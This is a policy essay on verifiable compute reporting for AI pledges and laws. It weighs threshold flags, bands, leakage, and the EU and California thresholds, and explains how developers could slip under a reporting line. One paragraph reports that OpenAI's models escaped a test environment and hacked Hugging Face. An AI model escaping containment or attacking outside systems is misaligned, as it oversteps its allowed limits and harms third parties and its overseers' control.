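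With the 32% chance of discovery in Gan's example, the chance of a breach after a "no" would be 11%, not much lower than the original 15%. But deterrence also lowers v. If the risk of exposure put off half of the developers that would otherwise have cheated, v would be 7.5%, and the chance of a breach after a "no" would fall to about 5%. Readers who ignore deterrence will underestimate what the checks achieve, but those who assume it works may have too much confidence in weak checks.

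The formula leaves out false accusations. If the checks also led to false accusations against 5% of compliant developers, then at d = 0.5 there would be about 43 false accusations and 75 correct ones, so more than a third would be wrong. Members of a pledge would need a way to investigate an accusation before they responded by breaking the cap themselves.

A more detailed report can raise d by making a lie easier to check, but not always. Suppose the rival used 2 × 10^26 FLOP, and outsiders have an estimate that is accurate to within a factor of 3. As far as they can tell, the true figure could be anywhere from 6.7 × 10^25 to 6 × 10^26, so the estimate does not contradict a "no". It would contradict a claimed figure of 5 × 10^25, but a careful liar would claim 9 × 10^25, which fits the estimate as well as the "no" did. A total on its own therefore adds little to d.

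Several linked figures, such as those DeepSeek published for V3, are harder to fake than a single figure, but a dishonest developer could still shrink the token count and the chip-hours in proportion. To catch this, the reader needs evidence from outside the developer's control, such as a cloud provider's bill, electricity records, or an estimate of the parameter count based on the model's speed and price. A series of reports also helps, because the developer has to keep its figures consistent with later models and with the chips it is known to own.

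This extra detail increases leakage if the developer publishes it instead of showing it only to an auditor. *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (Amodo, 2026) describes technical tools that could also limit leakage by checking a few narrow claims while hiding the model, its training data and other details.

### The trade-off between transparency and security

Arms control negotiators face a similar problem. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) models two states, one of which might secretly arm while the other monitors it. A deal lasts only if the monitoring deters cheating without revealing so much that the monitoring state would gain more from exploiting what it learns than from keeping the deal. Sometimes any monitoring that would deter cheating reveals too much, and then no deal is possible.

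If monitoring revealed only whether a state was arming, the two states in the model could always find a workable deal without perfect monitoring, even when the temptation to cheat was strong. Deals fail because inspectors also see other things. Iraq had suspended its programmes for weapons of mass destruction by 1996, yet it kept obstructing the most intrusive inspections because, Coe and Vaynman argue, it feared the United States would use the access to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, Britain resisted inspections that might have exposed its military weaknesses. The great powers did agree to limit construction of large warships, which they could count by spying, without admitting inspectors.

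A big data centre, like a warship, is hard to hide. But outsiders cannot easily tell from its size or power use whether it is training a model or serving customers, or how much of its capacity went into one run. To find out, they need the developer's cooperation, but the compute figure is closely tied to secrets about data and efficiency. Coe and Vaynman note that voluntary reports "may enable unintended inferences about undisclosed information". Estimating a rival's training tokens from its compute total is one such inference.

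Companies may be willing to reveal even less than the states in the model, where a deal becomes unsafe when one side would rather break it and exploit what it has learned. An AI developer could copy a rival's promising research direction and still keep a pledge about compute, so the rival would lose out even if everyone complied.

In the running example, the members need a minimum d to trust one another, and each can accept only limited leakage. If publishing more were the only way to raise d, many pledges would fail because they couldn't meet both requirements. An auditor who sees the records makes agreement easier, provided the developer trusts the auditor to keep them secret.

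### When knowing a rival's position adds risk

Even an honest, well-verified figure could have bad effects. *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models teams competing to build the first powerful AI. Each team has a capability between 0 and μ and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. The team with the highest score, capability minus safety, wins. The winner then causes a disaster with probability 1 minus its safety level. The teams also have a level of enmity, e. At e = 0 a team does not mind who wins, and at e = 1 it considers a rival's success as bad as a disaster.

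When all capabilities are public, the leading team can see when a rival is close behind, and it cuts corners as a result. It chooses a safety level equal to its lead over the second team divided by e, up to a maximum of 1. With e = 1, a lead of 0.8 means a 20% chance of disaster, and a lead of 0.2 means an 80% chance.

For two teams with e = 1 and μ = 2, the formulas give a 42% chance of disaster if capabilities are public, 33% if each team knows only its own, and zero if neither team knows even its own. Public knowledge can be safer when enmity is low and cutting corners strongly affects who wins. With e and μ both at 0.5, the chance of disaster is 67% with public knowledge and 78% when each team knows only its own capability. Armstrong and colleagues also note that secrecy makes it harder to build trust, which matters if the teams want an agreement.

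In their model the highest score always wins. *Uncertainty, Information, and Risk in International Technology Races* (Emery-Xu, Park and Trager, 2023) adds luck, so a team that is slightly behind can still win. Public knowledge is then riskier than private knowledge only if small leads are very likely to decide the race. Otherwise it is safer overall, because rivals who discover that they are far apart compete less, and that reduction in risk outweighs the extra danger when they discover that they are close.

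The paper illustrates both effects with the Cold War. In the late 1950s, Nikita Khrushchev boasted about Soviet missile production, and the US Air Force privately estimated that the Soviet Union was far ahead. The United States responded by building missiles quickly. By 1961 it had 40 long-range missiles and learned that the Soviet Union had only 4. An accurate figure would have removed much of the reason to hurry. Accurate information had the opposite effect in 1957, when the public launch of Sputnik revealed that the Soviet satellite programme was slightly ahead. The United States sped up its own programme and launched a satellite four months later. These examples help explain the theory but do not test it.

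There is a little experimental evidence. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment*, Fernández Domingos and Han (2026) paired up 338 participants, who chose each round between a safe option and an unsafe one that moved them forward faster. Participants chose the unsafe option more often after seeing their opponent do so. They also tended to choose it more when they were behind, but this effect was statistically significant in only one of the two main analyses. The researchers looked for these patterns after their planned hypotheses had failed, so the results are tentative.

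The race models do not include a pledge, which limits how far their results apply to compute reports. An exact figure reveals whether a rival has complied and how close it is. In Fudenberg and Koh's models, seeing a rival hold back helps a firm do the same, but in Armstrong and colleagues' model, seeing that a rival is close leads a team to take more risks. A threshold flag therefore has an advantage over an exact figure, because it shows compliance while revealing relatively little about how close the rival is. Publishing trends is riskier than publishing a flag. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* warns that if a company revealed a large shift of compute towards internal use, competitors might feel compelled to speed up their own research.

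### The case for total research transparency

The AI Futures Project, a forecasting group, calls for the opposite of a minimal report in Plan A, its proposal for an AI agreement between the United States and China. Under the plan, which Cotra (2026) discusses in *Total research transparency would be nice*, everyone could see nearly everything that an AI researcher can see, including training code and results, and could run the same experiments. The main exceptions are customer data and the models' parameters, which even the researchers could not view directly.

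Cotra's argument comes partly from her work at METR, which evaluates AI risks. For a report on the risk of losing control of AI, METR had to justify each question to the companies in advance. Lawyers and communications staff reviewed the answers, and for months only a small group at METR could see all of them. With total transparency, outsiders would not have to guess beforehand which facts would matter. They could see whether a company was following a rule, and researchers at rival companies could point out violations as they happened. Rules would not need to cover every edge case either. Under a compute pledge, disputes over abandoned branches, teacher models and synthetic data would be much easier to settle.

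Under this plan, d in the running example would be close to 1, and a developer would have almost no technical secrets left. Cotra accepts that the plan would destroy extremely valuable intellectual property and require the United States to give up much of its lead over China.

It would also put the countries in more danger if the agreement failed. Followers could copy the leader's methods and so catch up faster after a secret restart. Gan finds that a follower that is still six months behind but has as much compute as the leader catches up in 4.4 months instead of 12, and that deterring it takes about 2.7 times as much monitoring. Sharing research would probably shorten the time further. Armstrong and colleagues' model suggests that the race would then restart with the rivals close together and aware of it, which is when they have most reason to cut corners.

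Cotra thinks the world will most likely have to settle for a more limited system built on third-party auditing. Such a system could support a compute pledge even if rivals got only a flag or a range.

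## Reporting only whether a threshold was crossed

A threshold flag shows only whether a training run used more than a stated amount of compute. Laws in the European Union and California already set such thresholds, and on December 4, 2026 Anthropic voluntarily disclosed a loosely worded flag about its own models. A pledge would need tighter wording than any of these, because rivals would rely on the flag when deciding whether to keep holding back themselves.

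### Choosing what the flag covers

The natural place for the threshold is the pledge's cap, because a "yes" then shows that the developer broke the pledge. A yes-or-no report reveals the most information, one bit, when the threshold is at the reader's median estimate, which is 3 × 10^25 FLOP in the running example. With the threshold at the cap of 10^26, the report reveals 0.6 bits on average. At 10^27 it reveals only about 0.01, because almost everyone already expects a "no". Developers who want to reveal little will therefore push for a high threshold, but a report based on a threshold well above the cap reveals almost nothing about compliance.

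A reporting threshold below the cap can give advance warning. The cluster of 100,000 H100 chips described earlier would pass 5 × 10^25 FLOP after about two weeks and reach the cap two weeks later. If the developer had to report passing the lower threshold immediately, its rivals would have two weeks to ask what it planned to do next.

The members also have to decide whether the flag covers each run or everything a developer trains over some period. A company that trains four models at 9 × 10^25 FLOP each can answer "no" four times, despite using 3.6 × 10^26 FLOP in total. Per-run reporting is enough if the pledge is meant to limit how powerful any one model becomes. If it is meant to slow the company's research overall, the members need a second, cumulative threshold, perhaps 3 × 10^26 FLOP a year. The cumulative flag cannot replace the per-run flag, because a company that ran hundreds of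 small experiments might cross the cumulative threshold without ever training a large model.

Flags about finished runs are easier to check than flags about planned ones, since the records already exist. Flags about planned runs are more useful for early warning, but a developer that honestly answers "no" may later change its plans. The pledge would have to require the developer to correct its answer before it crosses the threshold. Announcing a "yes" in advance would also reveal to rivals that a bigger model is coming, which is the sort of plan developers try to hide.

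Finally, a pledge can require a report only when a run crosses the threshold, or it can require every member to state "not crossed" at regular intervals. The second is much better because a developer that wants to hide a run can't just stay silent. Somebody has to sign a false statement, and the engineers who worked on the run will know that it is false. A suitable statement might be: "Since our last report, no training run that we started, continued or finished, whether or not we released the model, has passed 10^26 FLOP under the agreed counting rule."

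### What silence implies

Without such a requirement, readers have to interpret silence. The economists Sanford Grossman and Paul Milgrom showed in separate papers in 1981 that silence can reveal a lot. They considered sellers who know the quality of their goods and can prove it at no cost. The seller with the best goods proves it. Buyers then expect lower quality from everyone who stayed quiet, so the next-best seller speaks up too. This process, which economists call unravelling, continues until only the seller with the worst goods is silent.

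The same thing could happen with compute. Imagine that ten developers' largest runs used 1, 2, 3 and so on up to 10 units of compute, where a unit is 10^25 FLOP, and that readers trust developers more if they used less. Readers assume that a developer that doesn't report its figure used the average amount, 5.5 units. The developers at 1 to 5 look better if they reveal their figures, so they do. The average among the rest is now 8, so the developers at 6 and 7 reveal theirs too. The developer at 8 follows, then the one at 9, and readers can infer that the last developer used 10 units.

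In practice, most AI developers stay silent about compute. Robert Verrecchia's 1983 paper *Discretionary Disclosure* explains why unravelling can stop. If disclosure harms a firm, for example by helping its competitors, then a firm with only moderately good news keeps it to itself. Suppose that revealing a figure harms each of the ten developers as much as looking two units worse. At first, only the developers at 1 to 3 gain by disclosing. Their disclosures raise the silent average to 7, so the developer at 4 now gains by disclosing too. That raises the average to 7.5, and the developer at 5 follows. The silent average is then 8, so the developer at 6 would look two units better by disclosing, which would only offset the harm. It stays silent, as do the four developers above it, and readers know only that each of the five is somewhere from 6 to 10.

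A flag reveals less than an exact figure, so more developers should be willing to give one, and refusing should look more suspicious. How much more depends on how many compliant developers also refuse. In the running example of 1,000 imaginary rivals, 150 have broken the cap. Assume that these 150 stay silent rather than lie. If a tenth of the compliant developers also stay silent, 235 are silent in total, and the chance that a silent one has broken the cap is 64%. If half of the compliant developers stay silent, the chance is 26%. If nine-tenths do, it is 16%, hardly more than the 15% the reader started with.

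The last case is closest to the situation today. Nearly all developers say nothing about 10^26 FLOP, so readers can infer little from any one developer's silence. If a pledge required a statement every quarter, a missing statement would itself be a breach, whatever the reason for it.

### The lines in EU and Californian law

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model has "high-impact capabilities", and therefore poses a systemic risk, if its training used more than 10^25 FLOP in total. The developer must notify the European Commission, but may argue that the model does not pose a systemic risk. The Commission can also designate a model below the threshold because of its capabilities or number of users.

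The Act requires the Commission to publish a list of the models that pose a systemic risk and to keep it up to date, while protecting trade secrets. The Act sets no deadline for publication, and it is unclear whether the Commission has published the list. Even a complete list would not show exactly which models crossed the compute threshold. A model could be listed for reasons other than compute, and a model above 10^25 FLOP could be missing because its developer had persuaded the Commission that it posed no systemic risk.

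The regulator can learn much more than the public. Mätzler reports in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the EU's AI Office gained its enforcement powers on August 2, 2026 and sent developers its first formal requests three weeks later. The documentation that developers must keep for the Office includes their training compute, and the Commission can fine a company up to 3% of its worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, for supplying false information. A public report that a model crossed a threshold is far more useful when a regulator has the exact figure and can punish false reporting.

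California's threshold is ten times higher. Its 2025 law, usually called SB 53, defines a "frontier model" as one trained with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations. The California Department of Technology's *Transparency in Frontier AI Act* reproduces the definition, which includes the compute for later fine-tuning, reinforcement learning and other material changes the developer makes to an earlier model. A company becomes a "frontier developer" once it has begun training a model on which it intends to use that much compute. Stricter duties apply to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue.

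SB 53 does not require anyone to say publicly that a model crossed the 10^26 FLOP threshold. It does require a developer to publish a transparency report when it releases a new frontier model, but developers publish similar reports for smaller models too, so a report is only weak evidence that a model crossed the threshold. A missing report for a major model would be more informative, since it would mean either that the model was below the threshold or that the developer had broken the law.

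The state has to review these definitions every year. By law, reviewers must favour definitions that are simple, that a developer can apply before training begins, and that outsiders can verify. A FLOP threshold meets the first two criteria well, but it is hard for outsiders to verify unless somebody other than the developer can see the records. Recommendations that California published in November 2026 would help with this. According to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), companies would have to undergo independent testing and verification at every stage of training, development and deployment.

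### Anthropic's statement of December 4, 2026

In February 2025, Anthropic told Ethan Mollick, a Wharton professor who writes about AI, that Claude 3.7 Sonnet would not be considered a 10^26 FLOP model, and he published the remark. In December 2026, Sam McCandlish, one of Anthropic's founders, wrote on X that most "of the Claude models we released this year" had used less than 10^26 FLOP, including some that had pushed the frontier of capabilities, and that "in many cases they used considerably less". A forum user, backslashN (2026), reports in *backslashN's Shortform* that McCandlish then clarified that the figure includes post-training and reinforcement learning, as California's definition does.

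"Most" could mean anything over half. If Anthropic had released a dozen models during the year, five of them, including the most powerful, could have used more than 10^26 FLOP. His remark about the frontier rules out the possibility that only small, cheap models were below the threshold. But a model can advance the frontier in March and be ordinary by December, so the remark does not show whether Anthropic's strongest model at the time of the post was below the threshold.

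The word "released" matters just as much, because it leaves internal models out of McCandlish's statement. On the same day, Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, published charts of how the company's models had improved since 2023. *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), from the Chinese technology site 机器之心, points out that the charts include three internal models, from August, September and November 2026, that Anthropic has not released. The November model scored well above Fable 5.2, the strongest Claude model available to the public. A pledge on training runs would have to cover all three internal models.

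If every model had been below the line, Anthropic could have said "all", which would have made McCandlish's point more strongly. By Grossman and Milgrom's argument, its choice of "most" suggests that at least one model was above. Verrecchia's argument makes this less certain, since Anthropic might have preferred to leave rivals guessing about its best model. Anthropic had not promised to stay under 10^26 FLOP, so a larger run would not have broken any commitment. If it had made that promise, saying "most" would have come close to admitting that it had broken it.

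Within hours, readers started trying to work out which models had crossed the threshold. Vladimir Nesov, who writes detailed estimates of AI companies' training runs, replied to backslashN that the statement was consistent with Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, using more than 10^26 FLOP, and probably Opus 5.5 as well. He thought Opus 4.5 to 4.8 were probably below the threshold, and that Opus 5.0 possibly was too. The statement does not cover Opus 4.5, which Anthropic released in November 2025.

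Nesov then revised his estimate of how Anthropic had trained the Opus 4 series. He had previously guessed 3 × 10^26 FLOP, with about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens per active parameter. He now guessed about 450 billion active parameters and 60 tokens per active parameter, which implies 27 trillion training tokens instead of 78 trillion and, by the usual formula, about 7 × 10^25 FLOP. He also halved his estimate of the number of chips and decided that Anthropic had probably trained in 16-bit precision instead of 8-bit.

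He may be wrong about all of this, but the episode shows that a flag can reveal much more than the average in the running example. There, a "no" gave the reader only 0.2 bits because the reader already expected it. Nesov's earlier estimate was three times the threshold. If he had been as uncertain as the reader in the example, he would have given a "no" only a 17% chance, and hearing one would have given him 2.6 bits. His median would have fallen about fivefold, to 6 × 10^25 FLOP, close to his new guess. Developers should therefore work out what rivals currently believe before assuming a flag is harmless.

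IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a Chinese news report on McCandlish's post, says he accepted that the disclosure would hurt Anthropic competitively but thought the issue had become too important for continued secrecy. The main thing he revealed was probably the size of Anthropic's lead in efficiency. Rivals now know that somebody has trained frontier models with less than 10^26 FLOP, so a company that needed three times as much knows that more efficient methods exist.

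Kaplan's charts add to the leak by showing each model's pretraining loss, a measure of how badly the model predicts text after pretraining alone. A rival that combines the loss with an upper limit on compute can estimate how good Anthropic's pretraining methods are, even without the exact total. Nesov used the charts this way to infer that Opus 5.5 had probably benefited from new methods that get about three times as much out of each unit of compute. A developer might be comfortable publishing either the loss or the limit, but not both.

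### How developers can get under a line

The simplest way to avoid reporting a crossing is to stop training just below the threshold. By the relationship between compute and prediction error described earlier, a run of 9.5 × 10^25 FLOP should have only about 0.5% more error than one of 1.05 × 10^26, so the developer gives up almost nothing. This is a serious weakness in a law that uses the threshold to decide who has to follow its safety rules. But if developers have pledged to stay below the threshold, stopping just short of it keeps the pledge, and the other members have no grounds for complaint. Many runs may then end so close to the threshold that the counting rule determines whether they crossed it.

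It is harder to deal with developers splitting a run into stages to keep each one under the threshold. California's definition addresses this by adding later training to the original total, a rule that is likely to matter in practice. Nesov thinks that OpenAI and Anthropic now sometimes extend the pretraining of existing models instead of starting again, and he guesses that Fable 5.2 is Fable 5.0 with more training. If he is right, some models cross the threshold months after their first release, and developers would then have to update what they reported.

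A developer can also reuse compute by distilling a teacher model into a new one. Nesov suggests that Opus 4.8 might owe some of its ability to distillation from the larger Mythos 5. If so, Opus 4.8 could have used well under 10^26 FLOP while depending on a model that used well over that. The flag therefore has to cover every run, including those that produce teacher models for internal use. Two companies could still divide the work, with one training the base model and the other extending it, unless the pledge requires the second company to include the first one's compute in its total.

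Distributed training, in which several sites work on one model, doesn't change the definition, but it makes a false "no" harder to catch. A run of 10^26 FLOP lasting 100 days would need about 29,000 H100s at 40% of their peak speed. If the developer spread them evenly over ten rented sites, each site would perform 10^25 FLOP, and every cloud provider could honestly say that it had seen nothing near the threshold. Calculating the total would require the records from all ten sites.

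Distance used to make this impractical because the chips had to exchange updates constantly. In 2023 Google DeepMind researchers published DiLoCo, a method in which groups of chips train separately and combine their results only occasionally. In their tests with eight groups, it worked about as well as ordinary training while communicating 500 times less. A year later Prime Intellect used a version of it to train INTELLECT-1, a model of 10 billion parameters, on a trillion tokens at sites on three continents. That took about 6 × 10^22 FLOP, less than a thousandth of the cap in the example. Large developers also have good reasons to link their data centres, so a run spread over several sites would not be suspicious in itself.

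### How a line ages

A fixed threshold can become less useful in two opposite ways. Developers buy more chips, so more models cross it. They also learn to do more with the same compute, so models below it become more capable.

Early forecasts focused on the growing number of models above each threshold. In April 2025, *Trends in Frontier AI Model Count*, by Iyngkarran Kumar and Sam Manning, estimated that 103 to 306 models would be above 10^25 FLOP by the end of 2028, and 45 to 148 above 10^26 (both 90% ranges). Kumar and Manning expected the number of models added to rise each year.

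Two months later Epoch AI had identified just over 30 models above 10^25 FLOP, an average of about 13 a year since GPT-4 came out in March 2023. Reaching even the bottom of the forecast range would take about 21 new models a year from then on, which is plausible if the number of developers keeps growing. Only a few models, such as xAI's Grok 3, seemed likely to be above 10^26 FLOP.

Nobody outside the companies can say with confidence how many models are now above 10^26, because so many recent models have no compute estimate. But McCandlish's statement is a reason to expect fewer than outsiders had assumed. Anyone who relied on an estimate like Nesov's to count the Opus 4 models would have wrongly placed several above the threshold. The forecast for 10^26 could still turn out right by 2028 if developers use their growing stocks of chips for larger training runs, but a model no longer has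 to cross that threshold to be at the frontier.

According to IT之家, McCandlish attributed many recent gains in ability to better algorithms and expected progress to speed up as AI took over more of the research, even if training runs did not get much larger. Almost two years earlier, Caputo (2025) warned in *Governing AI Beyond the Pretraining Frontier* that laws relied too heavily on the idea that larger pretraining runs were the route to more capable AI, just as companies were turning to models that reason at length. California's definition partly addresses this by counting reinforcement learning, but like the other counting rules, it leaves out inference.

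McCandlish also blamed the line for a gap in enforcement. In the summer of 2026, OpenAI's models escaped from a test environment and hacked Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. *California’s first AI safety law didn’t cover the first rogue AI hacks* (Pho, 2026) reports that the state said the incident did not meet SB 53's threshold for reporting. OpenAI, which had opposed the law, asked California to strengthen it (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*).

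The incident may be weaker evidence against the 10^26 threshold than McCandlish suggests. SB 53 mostly limits reportable incidents to those that cause death or injury, or that reveal a substantially higher risk of catastrophe. A hack could fall outside that definition however much compute the model had used. If this one did, a lower threshold would not have helped, although a broader definition of an incident would have.

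As a remedy, Anthropic proposes lowering the threshold for large developers to 10^25 FLOP. It called 10^26 a starting point when it supported SB 53, and it has recommended the lower figure since June 2026. McCandlish said the change might affect Anthropic more than most companies. Anthropic cannot see its competitors' figures, but it believes it trains more efficiently than they do, so more of its capable models would fall between the two thresholds.

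The lower threshold would cover models that the current one misses, though not for very long. If the compute needed for a given level of ability falls threefold a year, a tenfold cut in the threshold offsets about 25 months of progress. If it falls fourfold a year, the cut offsets about 20 months. California could keep lowering the threshold through its annual review, but each cut would bring in more ordinary models, which is presumably why Anthropic wants to limit the rule to large developers.

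A threshold of 10^25 would also do little to identify violations of a 10^26 cap. In the running example, 83% of rivals would answer "yes", and most of them would be complying with the cap. That is acceptable to a regulator, because a "yes" only means that the developer has to follow some extra rules. But a member of a pledge would learn almost nothing about whether a rival had kept its promise.

Kumar and Manning also considered a moving threshold, which would cover every model trained with at least a tenth of the compute used in the largest training run so far. Their median forecast was that it would cover a steady 14 to 16 new models a year. Developers could apply this threshold only if they knew the size of the largest run, which the company behind it may want to keep secret. An auditor who saw all the figures in confidence could announce the threshold each year, but even a rounded threshold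 would reveal roughly how large the biggest run had been.

A threshold could also be set in a unit other than FLOP, such as pretraining loss. In November 2026 OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, published his company's pretraining loss over time. He proposed that developers adopt common limits based on loss and other measurements, and promise not to cross each limit until they had become better at understanding and monitoring AI. More efficient pretraining would not make a loss limit outdated in the same way as a FLOP threshold, because a model trained more efficiently would reach the limit with less compute. But Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, notes that loss does not depend on reinforcement learning. A developer could stay at the loss limit and keep improving its model through reinforcement learning, whereas a FLOP threshold would at least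 count that compute. Since each threshold partly covers what the other misses, developers could pledge to report whether they had crossed each one.

An ageing threshold is more dangerous in a pledge than in a reporting law, because rivals may relax when they see repeated, truthful "no" answers. backslashN concluded from Anthropic's statement that if frontier models need less than 10^26 FLOP, secret projects need fewer chips than the designers of international agreements assumed, and monitoring only the large clusters may not be enough. Nesov replied that this depends on how much compute the dangerous abilities require. He guessed that Fable 5.0 had used 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that the newest methods would reduce this to about 10^26, still a large run. The following year's methods would presumably reduce it further.

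### One line or several

A second, lower threshold could make a flag more useful without revealing much more. In the running example, the cap is 10^26 FLOP, and honest developers may disagree by 30% or more about how much compute a run used. Developers could also report whether a run passed 7 × 10^25 FLOP. A run below that threshold by one reasonable count will almost certainly be below the cap by the others. In the earlier worked example, the stricter count was 1.4 times the looser one, so a run of 7 × 10^25 FLOP by the looser count would be 9.8 × 10^25 by the stricter one, just under the cap.

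The table shows what different sets of lines would leak on average, if the answers are true.

| Lines reported, in FLOP | Chance of each answer, from lowest band to highest | Average leakage |
|---|---|---|
| 10^26 | 85%, 15% | 0.6 bits |
| 7 × 10^25 and 10^26 | 77%, 8%, 15% | 1.0 bits |
| 10^25 and 10^26 | 17%, 68%, 15% | 1.2 bits |
| 10^25, 7 × 10^25 and 10^26 | 17%, 60%, 8%, 15% | 1.6 bits |

Adding the threshold at 7 × 10^25 reveals 0.4 bits and identifies the 8% of runs close enough to the cap to need an auditor's attention. The threshold at 10^25 reveals more but doesn't help check compliance, because nobody doubts that a run of 2 × 10^25 is within the cap. It mainly shows rivals which developers are training small models.

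The extra line does not help against developers that lie. A developer that has broken the cap will claim to be in the lowest band, where it attracts the least attention. If checks catch or deter half of the 150 violators in the example, the remaining 75 will join about 770 honest developers in the band below 7 × 10^25. The chance that a developer reporting the lowest band has broken the cap is then 9%, compared with 8% after a plain "no", because the honest developers near the cap now report the middle band. Auditors would have to inspect some developers in the lowest band at random, as well as everyone in the middle band.

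Two thresholds seem right for most pledges, one at the cap and one far enough below it to allow for disagreements about how to count compute. The lower one can also give members an early warning during a run, if they want one. At 7 × 10^25 FLOP, the cluster of 100,000 H100s would still be about nine days from the cap.

Separate flags can also together reveal a more precise figure than their publishers intended. If the EU listed a Claude model because its training compute exceeded 10^25 FLOP, and Anthropic confirmed that the same model used less than 10^26, rivals would know the range even though neither the Commission nor Anthropic had published it.

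## Reporting a range

A range report shows whether the figure is above or below several thresholds at once, so the members of a pledge have to decide where to put the edges of the bands and how far apart. If they choose badly, the report can fail to show whether anyone broke the cap and still help rivals estimate the real figure.

### Drawing the bands

The top of each band should be the same multiple of its bottom, so that bands span equal ratios rather than equal amounts of compute. Suppose the members divided the range up to a cap of 10^26 FLOP into four bands of 2.5 × 10^25 each. The top band would reveal a developer's figure to within a factor of 1.3, while the bottom band would cover everything from a tiny experiment to a large commercial model. Rivals' estimates of one another's compute are usually off by a multiple rather than a fixed amount, so bands with a constant ratio hide about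 the same amount from them at every size.

One of the band edges has to be at the cap. In the running example, the reader starts with a 15% chance that the rival has broken a cap of 10^26 FLOP. Suppose one band ran from 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^26 FLOP. Out of 1,000 such rivals, about 480 would report that band, and about 125 of those would have broken the cap. The chance of a breach after such a report is therefore 26%, so the report would cast suspicion on about 350 compliant developers without proving anything against those that broke the cap. Worse, a developer that had used 2 × 10^26 FLOP could report the band truthfully. An auditor would find nothing wrong with its statement, so the developer would have no reason to fear exposure.

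If one band ends at the cap, a truthful range shows exactly as much about compliance as a threshold flag, and narrower bands show no more. Suppose the members split each tenfold band into two roughly threefold ones, so that the band from 10^25 FLOP to the cap of 10^26 is divided at 3.2 × 10^25. The reader gives the lower and upper halves chances of 35% and 33%, and the average leakage rises from 1.2 bits to 2.1. For the developer in the earlier example, which used 5 × 10^25 FLOP, a rival could now estimate the training data at 26 to 83 trillion tokens instead of 8 to 83 trillion. The rival could also tell that the developer had used 16–50% of the compute typical for its test scores, instead of 5–50%.

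Narrow bands make it easier to follow the growth of training compute and to compare a report with outside estimates. How much a band reveals depends on how good those estimates already are. A tenfold band adds little to Epoch AI's best estimates unless one of its edges falls inside the estimated interval, but a threefold band would give rivals new information about nearly every model. For the newest models, even a tenfold band reveals a lot, and a band wide enough to avoid this would be of little use.

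Counting errors also limit how narrow the bands can be. Under the European Commission's 30% margin of error, a developer whose reported figure is close to an edge may belong in a neighbouring band. If figures are spread evenly on a logarithmic scale, this affects about a quarter of developers with tenfold bands, more than half with threefold bands and nearly nine in ten with twofold bands. Tenfold bands with an edge at the cap are therefore a sensible default. The members can add one more edge just below the cap to identify close cases for an auditor.

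### What a change of band reveals

A series of reports reveals the most when the band changes. Suppose a developer reports every quarter and the compute used for its largest run grows steadily at fourfold a year. The figure then grows by a factor of about 1.4 between reports. If the reported band changes from "10^24 to 10^25" to "10^25 to 10^26", rivals can infer that that quarter's figure is probably between 10^25 and 1.4 × 10^25, which is almost as informative as a rounded figure.

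A second move up a band reveals the growth rate. With threefold bands, this developer would cross 10^25 FLOP and then 3.2 × 10^25 about ten months later. Rivals could estimate the figures between the two dates and predict that the developer would reach the cap in another ten months. These estimates are less reliable because developers' runs grow in jumps. A company that goes from 6 × 10^24 FLOP straight to 3 × 10^25 also moves up one tenfold band, and rivals who assumed smooth growth would guess less than half the true figure.

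Compute does accumulate smoothly within a single run, so live reports are more revealing. The cluster of 100,000 H100 chips described earlier would pass 10^25 FLOP after about three days and 3.2 × 10^25 after about nine. Anyone who knew both dates could calculate the cluster's speed, and from that roughly how many chips it had. A developer that has to give early warning during a run should give it to an auditor, or report only one lower threshold.

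For other purposes, the members could report finished runs once a year, on a fixed date. At fourfold annual growth, a change of band would then place the figure within a factor of 4 of the edge, which is much less precise than a factor of 1.4. However, a breach could go unreported for most of a year.

### Bands on several attributes

A rival can also combine a compute band with bands for other things. Suppose a developer says that a dense model has 100 to 500 billion parameters and that it trained on 10 to 20 trillion tokens. By the formula C ≈ 6ND, the lowest possible compute is

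6 × (1 × 10^11) × (1 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^24 FLOP

and the highest is

6 × (5 × 10^11) × (2 × 10^13) = 6 × 10^25 FLOP

The developer has given a tenfold range for compute without mentioning compute. If it then reports a compute band of 10^25 to 10^26, the two ranges overlap from 10^25 to 6 × 10^25, a sixfold range. The ends of that range are also less likely than the middle, since compute would reach the maximum only if the model's size and data were both at the top of their bands.

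The calculation is much less informative for a mixture-of-experts model such as DeepSeek-V3, which would fall in a band of 500 billion to 1 trillion parameters although only 37 billion are active. A rival who knew only the total size could set an upper limit on the compute but would learn little about the minimum.

Readers can estimate compute from the number of chips and the training time, just as they can from parameters and tokens. OpenAI said that it built GPT-6 Astra on its largest training run yet, using more than 100,000 GPUs at its Stargate site in Texas (Axios, *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts*, 2026). If OpenAI also reported a training time of one to three months, and 100,000 chips each performed 10^15 useful operations per second throughout, which is plausible for recent chips, the run took between 2.6 × 10^26 and 7.8 × 10^26 FLOP. Two vague statements,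 one made to reporters at a product launch, would be enough to place the run well above the cap in the running example.

Developers should test a proposed range against everything else they publish, because a rival may be able to use other disclosures, such as a press release, to narrow a tenfold range to a twofold one.

### The EU's documentation form

The European Union asks for different levels of precision depending on who will read the answer. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign to help show that they comply with the AI Act, includes a Model Documentation Form. The table gives the form's rules for the items most closely related to compute. "National authorities" are the member states' regulators, and "downstream companies" are those that build products on the model.

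| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | Two significant figures | Band | Band |
| Amount of training data | Two significant figures | One significant figure | – |
| Training time | Days elapsed and chip-days, one significant figure each | Under 1 month, 1–3, 3–6 or over 6 months | – |
| Training compute | Two significant figures, such as 2.4 × 10^25 | Order of magnitude, such as 10^24 | – |
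| Energy used in training | Two significant figures | Two significant figures | – |

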